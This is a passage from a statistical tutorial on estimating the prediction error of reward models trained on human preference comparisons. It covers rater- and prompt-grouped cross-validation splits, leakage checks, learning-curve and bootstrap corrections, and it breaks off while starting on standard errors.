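where L₁(ŷ) is the loss when y = 0 and L₂(ŷ) is the amount by which the loss changes when y = 1 instead. Now compare the expected loss in cross-validation with the expected loss on future comparisons. If the predictions have the same distribution in both cases, the average of L₁(ŷ) is the same and cancels. The average of L₂(ŷ) × y equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance. The product also cancels, which leaves

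generalisation error − expected cross-validation error = Cov(L₂(ŷ), y) in cross-validation − Cov(L₂(ŷ), y) on future comparisons.

Both covariances partly reflect real predictive skill, because the prediction and the choice both depend on the content of the responses. This part is the same in both covariances, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference comes from the raters and prompts that the test data share with the training data. A model trained on a rater's other comparisons makes predictions that match that rater's choices more closely than a new rater's.

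For the error rate, ŷ is 0 or 1 and L₂(ŷ) = 2ŷ − 1, so the bias is twice the difference between the covariances of ŷ and y. If the rater and the model each pick the first response half the time, accuracy is ½ + 2 Cov(ŷ, y). If the covariance were 0.12 in a random split and 0.10 on new raters and prompts, the apparent accuracy would be 0.74 and the true accuracy 0.70.

For log loss, L₂(ŷ) = ln(ŷ / (1 − ŷ)). In the Bradley-Terry model, this equals the score difference r_A − r_B, where A is the first response. A random split therefore underestimates log loss by the extra covariance between score differences and choices. If a model becomes very confident on its training prompts, the bias can be much larger for log loss than for error rate.

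These results apply to models trained on as many comparisons as each round of cross-validation uses, so they don't account for the accuracy lost by training on fewer comparisons. Yuval and Rosset also use their formula to correct the cross-validation estimate, as the next section explains.

### A model that learns every rater and prompt

The following constructed case gives each split a different error. Raters state how strongly they prefer one response to another on a continuous scale with a variance of 1. Rater i's answer on prompt j is

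y_ij = μ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij,

where u_i is an effect of the rater with variance 0.1, v_j is an effect of the prompt with variance 0.3, and the remainder ε_ij has variance 0.6. These are variances of the answers themselves, unlike the variance components of prediction errors in the running example. Yuval and Rosset use the same additive structure for repeated observations of the same entities on different days. A known entity on a new day corresponds to a known rater on a new prompt.

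Suppose the model has enough data to learn μ and the effect of every known rater and prompt exactly. It predicts an effect of zero for a new rater or prompt, as that is the average. Under squared error, its expected loss is the variance of whatever it could not predict:

| | Known prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Known rater** | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| **New rater** | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0 |

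In this example, the estimate for the same learning method is 0.6 with a random split and 1.0 with a two-way split. The model has learned nothing beyond the overall mean that helps with new raters and prompts, but the random split makes it appear to explain 40 per cent of the variance.

The table also gives the expected loss for a mixture of cases. For example, if every prompt is new and 30 per cent of future comparisons come from known raters, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.97.

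The covariance formula needs an extra term here, because this model's predictions vary less for new raters and prompts than for known ones. Rabinowicz and Rosset's more general formula for squared error includes this change in variance. Both the variance of the predictions and their covariance with the answers fall from 0.4 to 0, so the bias is (0 − 0.4) + 2 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.4, which agrees with the table.

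### A pooled model that learns the average taste

A pooled reward model can't store an effect for each rater, but its training raters still influence it. Let t_i measure rater i's taste, such as how much they like long answers, and let τ² be the variance of t_i across the population. Suppose m raters each contribute the same amount of training data, and the model learns their mean taste t̄ exactly.

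For a new rater, t_i and t̄ are independent. The mean has variance τ²/m, so the expected squared error due to taste is

τ² + τ²/m = τ²(1 + 1/m).

A known rater's own taste is one of the m values in the mean, so t_i and t̄ have a covariance of τ²/m. The expected squared error is

τ² + τ²/m − 2τ²/m = τ²(1 − 1/m).

The optimism from testing on known raters is the difference, 2τ²/m. This is also what the covariance formula gives, since L₂(ŷ) = 2ŷ for squared error and the covariance is τ²/m for known raters and zero for new ones. With τ² = 0.1, the numbers are:

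| Training raters | Error for known raters | Error for new raters | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 0.0975 | 0.1025 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.0995 | 0.1005 | 0.001 |

When there are five raters, testing a pooled model on raters it was trained on makes the error from differences in taste look a third smaller than it is. The effect almost disappears with 200 raters.

For a given number of raters, the optimism is larger when some supply much more data than others. Suppose the model learns the mean of the raters' tastes, weighted by each rater's share of the comparisons. The optimism, averaged over comparisons, is then 2τ² times the sum of the squared shares. In the earlier example of five raters with unequal output, the shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Their squares add up to 0.4, so the optimism is 0.8τ², twice as much as with five equal shares. This is the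 same optimism as with 2.5 equal raters, so the number of raters can be a poor guide to how much an individual rater influences the model.

### Do ordinary splits suffice when clusters are small?

Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the Use of Cross-Fitting in Causal Machine Learning with Correlated Units*, argue that cross-fitting usually doesn't need special splits for correlated data. One of their results covers data with two kinds of cluster, such as raters and prompts. Suppose no rater or prompt has more than C comparisons, however large the dataset becomes. Each comparison then shares a rater or prompt with fewer than 2C others, so the number of correlated pairs grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, n, while the number of all pairs grows in proportion to n². Under some further conditions, the error that cross-fitting is meant to remove vanishes even if the analyst splits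 the data at random. In simulations with 500 datasets of each size, the two-way scheme of Chiang and colleagues gave more bias and variance than random splitting in small samples, but the difference disappeared in large ones.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to evaluating reward models, as Balkus and colleagues acknowledge. They accept that cross-validation gives a biased estimate of prediction error when data are correlated. Cross-fitting uses predictions to estimate something else, such as the effect of a treatment, whereas the goal of evaluation is to estimate the prediction error itself.

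The average-taste model supports a limited version of the argument. If no rater has more than C comparisons, there are at least n/C raters. With equal shares, the optimism is then at most 2τ²C/n, which goes to zero as the data grow.

For prompts the result is different, because a pooled reward model reads the prompt and can learn what raters chose on it. Return to the answers with a prompt variance of 0.3, and let every prompt have five comparisons by different raters. The model ignores who the rater is, so the rest of the variance is 0.7. If one comparison is held out and the model makes the best use of the other four, the remaining uncertainty about the prompt effect has variance

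1 / (1/0.3 + 4/0.7) = 0.11.

The expected loss is 0.81 on a prompt in the training data and 1.0 on a new one. Adding more prompts doesn't narrow this gap, since each prompt still has four comparisons in training. The bias depends on whether a typical test comparison is correlated with any in the training data, and depends little on the proportion of all pairs that are correlated.

The assumption of bounded clusters also fails for many preference datasets, because a company that wants more comparisons may give its existing contractors more work. With 40 contractors, the optimism from taste stays at 5 per cent of τ² no matter how many comparisons they make.

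For a pooled reward model trained on a crossed dataset with hundreds of raters, none of whom supplies a large share of the comparisons, a prompt-grouped split should give nearly the same error as a two-way split. When K = 5, it also keeps 80 per cent of the comparisons for training, while a two-way split keeps 64 per cent. Adaptive models and pooled models with few raters need a two-way split. If it is unclear which split to use, the analyst can fit the model once on a two-way split and compare its errors on the test prompts for known and new raters.

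### Nested data

In a nested design like PRISM's, where each prompt belongs to one rater, holding out a rater also holds out that rater's prompts. Splitting by rater therefore gives a test set in which both the raters and the prompts are new, without discarding any data. Splitting by prompt still leaves the same raters in both the training and test sets.

Known raters may be a bigger problem in nested data than the calculation for average taste suggests. People who write their own prompts leave clues about themselves in the wording, language and subject. A pooled reward model could learn that people who write prompts in a certain style tend to prefer short answers, and so learn about individual raters without seeing their identifiers. If the target is new raters, the safe choice is to hold out raters, even for a pooled model.

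Turns in the same conversation share text, so the analyst should never divide a conversation between training and test data. The analyst can hold out whole conversations to measure the error for known raters in new conversations. To measure the error for new raters, the analyst has to keep all of each rater's conversations in the same set.

### Pairs from one ranking

When a rater ranks several responses, the pairs from that ranking must also stay in the same set, because some pairs imply the answers to others. If the rater prefers A to B and B to C, those two pairs imply that A is preferred to C. Suppose an analyst splits the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses at random, putting each pair in training with a probability of 0.8. Two training pairs can't imply the answer to any of the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking, because no response lies between them. If one response lies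 between A and C, there is a 64 per cent chance that both pairs linking A and C through it are in training. With two responses in between, the chance that at least one of them provides such a link rises to 87 per cent. On average, two training pairs already imply the answer to about two thirds of the test pairs.

If comparisons from the same prompt appear in both the training and test sets, the test comparisons are not independent of the training data. A model that has learned from seven comparisons that one response is bad will probably predict an eighth comparison involving that response correctly. Putting all pairs from a prompt in the same set solves this, provided that every pair keeps its prompt's identifier. Ouyang and colleagues' method of treating all pairs from a prompt as one training item reduces overfitting, but it doesn't replace a split by prompt, because an analyst could still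 train on one person's ranking of the responses to a prompt and test on another person's.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Grouping by identifier fails if two identifiers stand for nearly the same prompt. The analyst should first group the prompts by their text:

1. Remove differences in capital letters, spacing and punctuation, and merge prompts that are then identical.
2. Link prompts that share a long passage, which catches templates with small changes.
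3. Link prompts with similar meanings, using a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are.
4. Treat every set of linked prompts as a single prompt when dividing the data.

It is difficult to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as linked. A strict threshold misses paraphrases, but a loose one can put much of the dataset into one group, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even when A and C are unalike. The simplest way to set the threshold is to read a sample of linked pairs near it.

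Removing every resemblance between training and test prompts can make the estimate too pessimistic. Yuval and Rosset require test comparisons to depend on the training data in the same way that future comparisons will. If several people in the training data ask whether God exists, and many future users will too, the model will benefit from that overlap in use as well as in testing. The analyst should then let such prompts appear in both sets, as long as the test raters are new. Duplicates that exist only because of how someone collected the data, such as a template that one customer sent 200 times, will not recur in the same way, so they should all go in the same set.

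### Unequal groups and thin blocks

Assigning raters to groups at random can produce groups of very different sizes. If one rater supplied 60 per cent of the comparisons, the round that tests on that rater has at most 40 per cent left for training. A common remedy is to sort the raters by number of comparisons, largest first, and put each in whichever group has the fewest comparisons so far. This balances the groups unless one rater supplied more comparisons than a whole group should hold. In that case, the analyst can cap the number of comparisons per rater by keeping a random sample, which also limits that rater's influence on a pooled model.

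Two-way blocks can contain few comparisons when the data are sparse. With K = 5, MultiPref would average about 1,250 comparisons per block, not counting ties. With K = 10, it would average just over 300. Averaging the blocks' error rates would give a comparison in a small block more weight than one in a large block. If the target weights comparisons equally, the analyst should instead divide the total number of errors across all blocks by the total number of test comparisons.

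### Adaptive models need a four-part split

An adaptive reward model learns in two stages, and each stage needs data of its own. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present a method in which a person's reward is a weighted sum of several base functions:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, the base functions φ are the same for everyone, and the weights λ are specific to rater i. The method first learns the base functions from a crossed dataset in which several people judge each prompt. It then keeps those functions fixed and estimates a new rater's weights from 10 to 20 answers. With simulated users, five answers were enough to beat a standard reward model.

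Measuring such a model's error on new raters and new prompts requires four sets of comparisons. The training set is for learning the base functions, and the validation set is for choosing settings such as the number of functions. The calibration set contains k comparisons from each new rater, which the model uses to estimate that rater's weights. The test set contains other comparisons by the same raters, on prompts that appear in none of the other sets.

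The calibration prompts can come from the training data, because in deployment the developer chooses which prompts to ask a new user about. Only the test prompts need to be new, because they represent what the user will ask later.

The test comparisons also need to be a random sample. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each calibration question where the model is most uncertain about the user, given the answers so far. Comparisons selected this way are unusual, so the error on them would be a poor estimate of the error on ordinary prompts. The analyst should therefore draw the test comparisons first and let the method choose its questions from the rest.

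### Choosing checkpoints and settings

During training, developers save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the lowest error on a validation set. They choose settings such as the learning rate the same way. The validation set needs the same kind of split as the test set. If the validation comparisons come from a random split, a checkpoint that has memorised training prompts gets a low validation error and may be chosen over one that does better on new prompts. Viljanen and colleagues note that the best settings for pair prediction depend heavily on how the test pairs overlap with the training data.

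The comparisons used to choose a model can't also supply the final estimate, because the lowest of several validation errors is partly luck. Pahikkala and colleagues showed this by adding features to a model one at a time, each time keeping the feature that most improved the cross-validation score. They trained on 500 drug-target pairs and used another 10,000 to measure the true performance. The ordinary cross-validation score soon became much too optimistic. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each round and tests on data that played no part in it, settled near the true performance. The bias was usually smaller when they tuned only one setting.

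For a two-way split with K = 5 at both levels and four candidate settings, nested cross-validation takes 25 × (25 × 4 + 1) = 2,525 fits, or 105 with diagonal blocks only. A single division into three parts is more realistic for large models. In the dataset of 250 raters and 2,000 prompts, the analyst could assign 160 raters and 1,280 prompts to training, 40 raters and 320 prompts to validation, and 50 raters and 400 prompts to testing. That gives about 20,480 comparisons for training, 1,280 for validation and 2,000 for testing. After choosing the settings, the analyst can retrain once on all 32,000 comparisons that involve no test rater and no test prompt. Baygin and colleagues point out that if the whole procedure was fixed in advance, nesting adds little to one evaluation on a large, untouched test set.

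Preparing the data can also leak information. Baygin and colleagues say that every step that learns from the data must leave out the test observations. An analyst can easily break this rule when computing majority labels. If the analyst takes the majority before splitting the data by rater, the training labels can include test raters' votes. The analyst should split the raters first and then take the majority among the training raters only.

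### Checking for leakage

Leakage occurs when training uses information about the test comparisons that would not be available in practice. It lowers the measured error without improving the model, so a surprisingly good result is a reason to check for it. The simplest check is to count the rater identifiers, prompt identifiers and response texts that appear in both the training and test data. For a two-way split, all three counts should be zero, except that stock responses such as a standard refusal may appear in both.

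Comparing the four errors from a single fit shows how much a leak could matter. If, for the same group of raters, the error is 0.22 on known prompts and 0.30 on new ones, the model has learned a good deal about individual prompts. If the two errors are equal, sharing prompts between the training and test sets would have done little harm. In a random split, the analyst can also sort the test comparisons by how many training comparisons have the same prompt. If the error falls as that number rises, this suggests leakage, although prompts with many comparisons may simply be easier.

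A test with altered labels avoids that ambiguity. Before splitting, the analyst picks half of the prompts at random and reverses every choice on them. The choices on each prompt remain consistent with one another, but they no longer follow a general rule about which responses people like. A model trained on these data should be 50 per cent accurate on new prompts. If it is 60 per cent accurate under a random split, it must be using other comparisons on the same prompts. This test can't detect near-duplicate prompts with separate identifiers, because the analyst decides independently whether to reverse the choices on each one.

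To look for near-duplicates, the analyst can find the most similar training prompt for each test prompt and see whether the error is lower where the match is close. The error may also be lower there because common subjects are easier to predict, so the analyst can then remove the close matches from training and refit the model. If the error rises on the affected test prompts and stays the same elsewhere, the close matches caused the low error.

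The final check compares the measured accuracy with the ceiling set by disagreement between raters. In the running example, no pooled reward model can be right more than about 75 per cent of the time, so a measured accuracy of 85 per cent on 2,000 comparisons would point to a fault in the split or the data. None of these checks covers the data used to train the underlying language model before reward training. That model may have been trained on the test prompts and their labels from the internet, and researchers have found such contamination in reward-model benchmarks.

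## Correcting for smaller training sets and remaining bias

A two-way split keeps test raters and test prompts out of training, so with K = 5 each reward model trains on only 64 per cent of the comparisons. If the developer then trains a final model on all of them, that model will probably be better than the ones the analyst tested, and the estimated error will probably be too high. Rabinowicz and Rosset mention this bias but leave it out of their analysis because it hardly matters when each round leaves out a single observation. It matters more here, since each round leaves out 36 per cent of the comparisons. A developer who deploys the tested model doesn't need to correct for this bias.

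### Reading the bias from a learning curve

A learning curve plots error against the amount of training data. Suppose the error rate falls by 1.5 percentage points each time the training data double. This curve is constructed, like the running example. If a model trains on a share s of the data, its error exceeds the final model's by

1.5 × log₂(1/s) points.

| Split | Share of data in training | Error too high by |
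|---|---|---|
| Two-way, K = 3 | 44% | 1.8 points |
| Two-way, K = 5 | 64% | 1.0 point |
| Two-way, K = 10 | 81% | 0.5 points |
| Prompt-grouped or rater-grouped, K = 5 | 80% | 0.5 points |

In the dataset of 250 raters and 2,000 prompts, a model trained on 32,000 comparisons had an error rate of 0.30. On this curve, a model trained on all 50,000 would have an error rate of about 0.29.

A random split with K = 5 also trains on 80 per cent of the data, which raises its estimate by 0.5 points. But its test comparisons share raters and prompts with the training set, which lowers the estimate. The two biases could cancel, but an analyst can't count on that, because the second depends on how much the model learns about individual raters and prompts.

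### Losing raters, prompts or comparisons

The curve above accounts only for the number of comparisons, but a two-way split removes whole raters and whole prompts. A random sample of 32,000 comparisons from the dataset would include nearly all 250 raters and 2,000 prompts, while a two-way split's training set of the same size includes only 200 raters and 1,600 prompts.

In the earlier model of average taste, the error for new raters includes a term τ²/m, where m is the number of training raters. Going from ten raters to eight raises this term by a quarter, whereas removing a fifth of each rater's comparisons leaves it unchanged, provided the model still learns the ten raters' average taste. With hundreds of raters, the term is tiny either way. Losing prompts is often the larger concern, because another comparison on a prompt that already has four usually adds less information than a first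 comparison on a new prompt.

A learning curve can include all three quantities:

error = c − b_R log₂(m) − b_P log₂(p) − b_D log₂(d).

Here p is the number of training prompts and d is the share of rater-prompt combinations that have a comparison, so the number of comparisons is m × p × d. Each slope b is the fall in error from doubling one quantity while the other two stay fixed. If all three slopes are 1.5 points, the formula reduces to the simple curve.

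To estimate the slopes, the analyst holds one two-way test block fixed and trains the reward model on smaller and smaller subsets of the remaining data. The results below are hypothetical.

| Training raters | Training prompts | Comparisons kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,600 | All | 0.300 |
| 100 | 1,600 | All | 0.305 |
| 200 | 800 | All | 0.320 |
| 200 | 1,600 | A random half | 0.304 |

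The slopes are 0.5 points per doubling for raters, 2.0 for prompts and 0.4 for density. The final model will have 250 raters and 2,000 prompts, an increase of 0.32 doublings in each, so its error should be lower by 0.32 × (0.5 + 2.0) = 0.8 points. An analyst who had only tried random halves would have predicted a gain of 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.3 points.

Every model should be tested on the same comparisons, so that random variation from the choice of test set largely cancels when one error rate is subtracted from another. Random variation from training doesn't cancel, so each row should be an average over several random training subsets. The error rate also can't keep falling along a straight line in log₂ of the amount of data. In the running example, no pooled reward model can have an error rate below about 0.25, so the curve must flatten before it reaches that level. It is fairly safe to extend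 the line by a third of a doubling, but not to ten times the data.

### Out-of-bag error and the .632 estimators

The bootstrap can estimate the error itself as well as its uncertainty. The analyst draws a bootstrap sample from the whole dataset, trains a model on it and tests the model on the comparisons that the sample left out. After many repetitions, each comparison has several models that never trained on it. The out-of-bag error is

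(1/n) Σ_i (average loss on comparison i over the models whose samples omit i).

A bootstrap sample contains about 63.2 per cent of the distinct comparisons, because the chance of missing a given comparison in n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368. Training on fewer distinct comparisons makes the out-of-bag error too high, as it does the error from a split. On the constructed curve, the bias is 1.0 point.

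Training error, the error of the full model on its own training data, is usually too low. In 1983 the statistician Bradley Efron proposed averaging the two:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × out-of-bag error.

With a training error of 0.10 and an out-of-bag error of 0.33, the .632 estimate is 0.245. The estimate is accurate if the true error lies 63.2 per cent of the way from the training error to the out-of-bag error. This condition fails for a model that fits its training data almost perfectly. Suppose the raters' choices are coin tosses and the model memorises all of them. Its training error is 0 and its out-of-bag error is 0.50, so the .632 estimate is 0.316, although its true error on new comparisons is 0.50.

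Efron and Robert Tibshirani introduced the .632+ estimator in 1997 to deal with this problem. It uses the no-information error γ, which is the error rate the model would have if its predictions were unrelated to the choices. If raters pick the first response with frequency q and the model predicts it with frequency r, then γ = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. When responses appear in random order, q is 0.5 and γ is 0.50 for any r. The estimator first measures overfitting on a scale from 0 to 1:

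R = (out-of-bag error − training error) / (γ − training error).

It then replaces the weight 0.632 with

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R),

which rises from 0.632 when there is no overfitting to 1 when the model does no better than guessing. The estimate is (1 − w) × training error + w × out-of-bag error. In the example, R = 0.23/0.40 = 0.575 and w = 0.80, so the .632+ estimate is 0.284. In the coin-toss case R and w are both 1, and the estimate is 0.50, which is correct.

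Even the .632+ estimate can be too low for a reward model. In the example, it subtracts 4.6 points from the out-of-bag error, while the learning curve justifies subtracting only 1.0. A large network's training error depends mostly on how long it trained. If more passes over the data reduced the training error from 0.10 to 0 and left the out-of-bag error at 0.33, the .632 estimate would fall to 0.209 and the .632+ estimate to 0.275, even though the model would be no better at predicting new comparisons.

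### Resampling raters and prompts

All of these estimators assume that comparisons are independent. If a prompt has five comparisons and a naive bootstrap sample omits one of them, the chance that it also omits the other four is 0.368⁴, or about 2 per cent. Out-of-bag error from such samples therefore estimates error for known raters and known prompts.

To estimate the error for new raters and new prompts, the analyst resamples raters and prompts separately, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap. The model trains on comparisons whose rater and prompt are both in the sample, and the test set consists of comparisons with neither. If the comparisons are spread evenly, the shares are:

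- rater and prompt both in the sample: 0.632² = 40 per cent
- only one of them in the sample: 2 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 46.5 per cent
- neither in the sample: 0.368² = 13.5 per cent

In the dataset of 50,000 comparisons, each model would train on about 20,000 distinct comparisons and be tested on about 6,800. On the constructed curve, training on 40 per cent of the data raises the error rate by 1.5 × log₂(1/0.40) = 2.0 percentage points, twice the bias of a two-way split with K = 5. If the final model's error rate is 0.29, the two-way out-of-bag error will be about 0.31.

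Duplicate comparisons can make the bias worse because they act like extra passes over the data, which can make the model overfit. If a rater is drawn twice and a prompt three times, that rater's comparison on that prompt appears six times. On average, each distinct comparison appears 2.5 times. The analyst can instead train on each distinct comparison once, which turns the method into a two-way split that holds out a random 37 per cent of raters and of prompts.

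The weight of 0.632 has no clear justification here, because Efron and Tibshirani worked with independent observations. With a training error of 0.10 and a two-way out-of-bag error of 0.31, it gives an estimate of 0.233. The obvious substitute, 0.40, is the share of distinct comparisons in a two-way sample, and it gives 0.184. Both estimates are impossible because the minimum error is about 0.25. Subtracting 2.0 percentage points from the out-of-bag error to correct for the smaller training set gives 0.29 and doesn't involve the training error.

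### Bias-corrected cross-validation

Another approach is to keep an ordinary random split, estimate how much the shared raters and prompts lower the error, and add that amount back. Rabinowicz and Rosset developed this correction for squared error and linear models, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. If future outcomes are unrelated to the training data, the correction is

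(2/n) Σ_i Σ_j h_ij Cov(y_i, y_j),

where h_ij is the weight of outcome j in the prediction of outcome i when i is held out. The correction is large when a prediction relies heavily on outcomes that are correlated with the one it has to predict.

For example, suppose five raters each give ten answers, the variance of the rater effect is 0.1, and the model predicts each answer as the average of the other 49. Nine of those 49 come from the same rater as the answer being predicted, and each has a weight of 1/49. The correction is 2 × 9 × (1/49) × 0.1 = 0.037. This is close to the optimism of 0.040 found earlier for a pooled model that learns the average taste of five raters.

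Reward models are not linear, and their usual losses are error rate and log loss. Yuval and Rosset estimate the correction for such cases by simulation, using their covariance formula from the previous section. Their method is a parametric bootstrap, which draws new outcomes from a fitted statistical model instead of resampling the data. For new raters and new prompts, the steps are:

1. Fit a mixed model to the real choices. This is a model with a fixed part, which depends on the content of the prompt and responses, and random effects for raters and prompts. Record the estimated variances of the random effects.
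2. Draw a new effect for every rater and every prompt from normal distributions with those variances.
3. Simulate a choice for every comparison, leaving the prompts and responses as they are.
4. Run cross-validation on the simulated choices and record L₂(ŷ) for each held-out comparison. For log loss this is the score difference, and for error rate it is 2ŷ − 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. For each comparison, calculate the covariance between L₂(ŷ) and the simulated choice across the repetitions.
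6. Average these covariances over all comparisons and add the result to the ordinary cross-validation error.

If the goal is to predict known raters' preferences on new prompts, the rater effects are the same in training and in use, so the correction should cover only the prompt effects. The analyst draws one set of rater effects, holds it fixed while simulating many sets of prompt effects, and calculates the covariance across those simulations. The analyst then repeats this for several draws of the rater effects and averages the results to get the final correction.

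When K = 5, the corrected estimate still describes models trained on 80 per cent of the data, so it also needs the learning-curve correction.

The main obstacle is compute, because step 4 requires training 1,000 reward models with 200 simulations and K = 5. Yuval and Rosset suggest two shortcuts for neural networks. The first is to start each training run from the parameters of the model fitted to all the data and stop after a limited number of steps. The second is to retrain only the last layer, using a fast approximation instead of a full fit. The second shortcut suits a reward model because its last layer is linear, so when the rest of the network is frozen, the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' internal states.

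Yuval and Rosset expect both shortcuts to underestimate the bias, because the shortcuts limit how much the predictions can change in response to the simulated choices. The underestimate could be large for a fine-tuned language model, since much of what it memorises about a prompt may be in the layers that stay frozen.

### Evidence from simulations and real data

Rabinowicz and Rosset tested their correction on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 400 observations in eight large clusters. The true squared error for new clusters was 60.00. The corrected estimate averaged 60.14 when they supplied the true variances of the random effects and 60.09 when they estimated them. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error. Single corrected estimates were much less accurate than the average, with a standard deviation of 12.07 using the true variances and 13.02 using estimated ones, so errors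 of a fifth in either direction were common. With only six clusters, estimating the variances raised the standard deviation from 14.43 to 16.04.

Yuval and Rosset's simulation of binary outcomes is closer to preference data because its clusters are crossed. Each of 2,000 datasets had 110 observations in ten clusters of one kind and five of another, and the goal was to estimate the error on new clusters of both kinds. They compared logistic regressions with two, seven and all ten of the predictors that affected the outcome. Ordinary cross-validation ranked the three models by log loss in exactly the wrong order, and the corrected version ranked them correctly on average. In a similar simulation with counts as outcomes, the full bootstrap correction removed the bias, and the standard deviation of its estimates was about 7 per cent smaller than ordinary cross-validation's. The fast approximation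 left some bias, but much less than with no correction.

Both pairs of researchers also used real data, where they could check the estimates against many clusters not used in training.

| Data | Training set | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases in a shop on Black Friday | All purchases by 100 customers | 900 other customers | Corrected estimate closer to the test error for all three models. It chose the best model and ordinary cross-validation did not |
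| California house values | 700 locations | 3,653 other locations | Corrected estimate closer for all three models, and it chose the best one |
| Smiles in photographs of celebrities | About 2,000 images of 100 people | 900 other people | Last-layer shortcut removed most of the bias |
| Hot water in New York Airbnb listings | About 2,000 listings in 100 small areas | 500 other areas | Restarted training reduced the bias, more successfully for error rate than for log loss |

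None of these experiments used a language model. The photograph experiment is the most relevant, because the model was a neural network and the goal was to estimate its performance on new people. Cross-validation and the correction together took about 50 minutes per training set on one graphics processor. But the network had only six layers, and it learned a task on which people rarely disagree.

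### When the random-effects model is wrong

The simulations drew their data from the same kind of random-effects model that the correction assumed, so they don't test how the method performs when that model is wrong. For a linear model with fixed weights, the effect of misestimating the covariances is easy to calculate because the correction is proportional to them. If the analyst in the example above estimated a rater variance of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the correction would be 0.018 instead of 0.037, and half the bias would remain. The method doesn't correct for correlations that the model leaves out, such as those between near-duplicate prompts with different identifiers.

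The form of the rater effect is a particular problem in preference data. Yuval and Rosset add one number per cluster (here, per rater) to the log-odds of the outcome. If the outcome is whether the rater chose the first response, that number represents the rater's tendency to pick whichever response comes first. A rater who prefers short answers would favour the first response on some comparisons and the second on others. If the order is random, the estimated variance of the rater effects could be close to zero even though raters' tastes differ widely, and the correction would then fail to account for those differences.

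A better model gives each rater a random slope, which is a coefficient that multiplies some difference between the responses:

log-odds of choosing A = f_A − f_B + t_i × (length_A − length_B) + v_j.

Here f is the part of the score that depends only on content, t_i is rater i's taste for length and v_j is the effect of prompt j. Rabinowicz and Rosset's simulation included random slopes, so the method can handle them, but the analyst has to know which differences raters care about. The prompt effect v_j also makes sense only if all raters compare the same two responses to that prompt. If raters rank nine responses, each response needs its own effect.

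A flexible network can also make the correction too small. If it memorises what raters chose on each prompt in step 1, its fixed part absorbs the prompt effects, and the estimated prompt variance is too low. The analyst can check for all these faults by also running one two-way split. On the constructed curve, the error from this split should be about 0.5 points higher than the corrected estimate, because the model trains on 64 per cent of the data instead of 80. A much larger gap suggests that the correction is too small.

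### Approximations that need one fit

Some formulas avoid retraining altogether. Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*, approximate the log loss from leaving out one cluster at a time. Per observation, their estimate is

training log loss + trace(J⁻¹K_c) / n.

J is the curvature of the total log loss at the fitted parameters. The method computes K_c from the gradients, which measure how strongly each observation pulls on each parameter. It sums the gradients within each cluster, squares each sum and adds the squares. If ten observations in a cluster pull equally in the same direction, they contribute 10² = 100 units, compared with 10 if the method squared each gradient separately. Correlated observations therefore increase the penalty.

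In simulations with 50 clusters, NICc was more accurate than the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common formula whose penalty depends only on the number of parameters. The advantage grew as the clustering became stronger. Qiu and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict deaths in a neonatal intensive care unit from 65,353 daily records of 2,964 infants. NICc selected the same first nine variables, in the same order, as 100-fold cross-validation that kept each infant's records together.

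Qiu and colleagues tested only one kind of cluster at a time. Their reasoning could be extended to crossed data by pairing each comparison's gradient with the gradient of every other comparison that shares its rater or prompt. The formula also assumes that leaving out a cluster changes the parameters only slightly, which is plausible for a reward model's last layer but doubtful for the whole network.

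*Risk and Cross Validation in Ridge Regression with Correlated Samples* (Atanasov et al., 2025) studies a similar shortcut, generalised cross-validation, which fails when samples are correlated. The paper's modified version requires the analyst to know the correlation structure.

### Comparing the methods

For a large reward model, a two-way split on diagonal blocks with a short learning curve is usually the most practical choice. It takes about eight fits and needs no model of raters' tastes. In the table, the bias sizes (in points) come from the constructed curve, and the bootstrap methods use 50 samples.

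| Method | Bias for new raters and new prompts | Variance | Reward models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, K = 5 | Too low if the model learns about raters or prompts, partly offset by 0.5 points | Low | 5 |
| Two-way split, K = 5, all blocks | 1.0 point too high | Low | 25 |
| Two-way split, K = 5, diagonal blocks | 1.0 point too high | Higher, since it tests a fifth of the comparisons | 5 |
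| Two-way split, K = 10, all blocks | 0.5 points too high | Low | 100 |
| Diagonal blocks with learning curve, K = 5 | Small if the curve is right | Higher, because the slopes are uncertain | 8 or more |
| .632, resampling comparisons | Far too low if the model nearly fits its training data | Low | 51 |
| .632+, resampling comparisons | Too low, but less so | Low | 51 |
| Two-way out-of-bag error | 2.0 points too high | Low | 50 |
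| Bias-corrected cross-validation, K = 5, 200 simulations | 0.5 points too high if the random-effects model is right | Higher with few raters or prompts | 1,006 |
| Bias-corrected cross-validation, last layer only | Some optimism likely to remain | Higher with few raters or prompts | 6 |
| NICc, log loss only | Small for regression, untested for large networks | Low with many clusters | 1 |

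## Standard errors and bootstrap intervals for a trained reward model

If the developer in the running example tested the same reward model on another 50 raters and 400 prompts, the error rate would differ slightly. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. The methods below treat the trained model as fixed and the test raters and prompts as random samples, so they leave out the variation that retraining would add. They need only a file with a rater ID, a prompt ID and a loss for each comparison.

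### The variance of an error rate

An error rate is an average of N zeros and ones. To find its variance, add the covariances of all pairs of comparisons, including each comparison paired with itself, and divide by N². In the running example, three groups of pairs contribute:

- The 2,000 comparisons each have a variance of 0.21, which adds 420.
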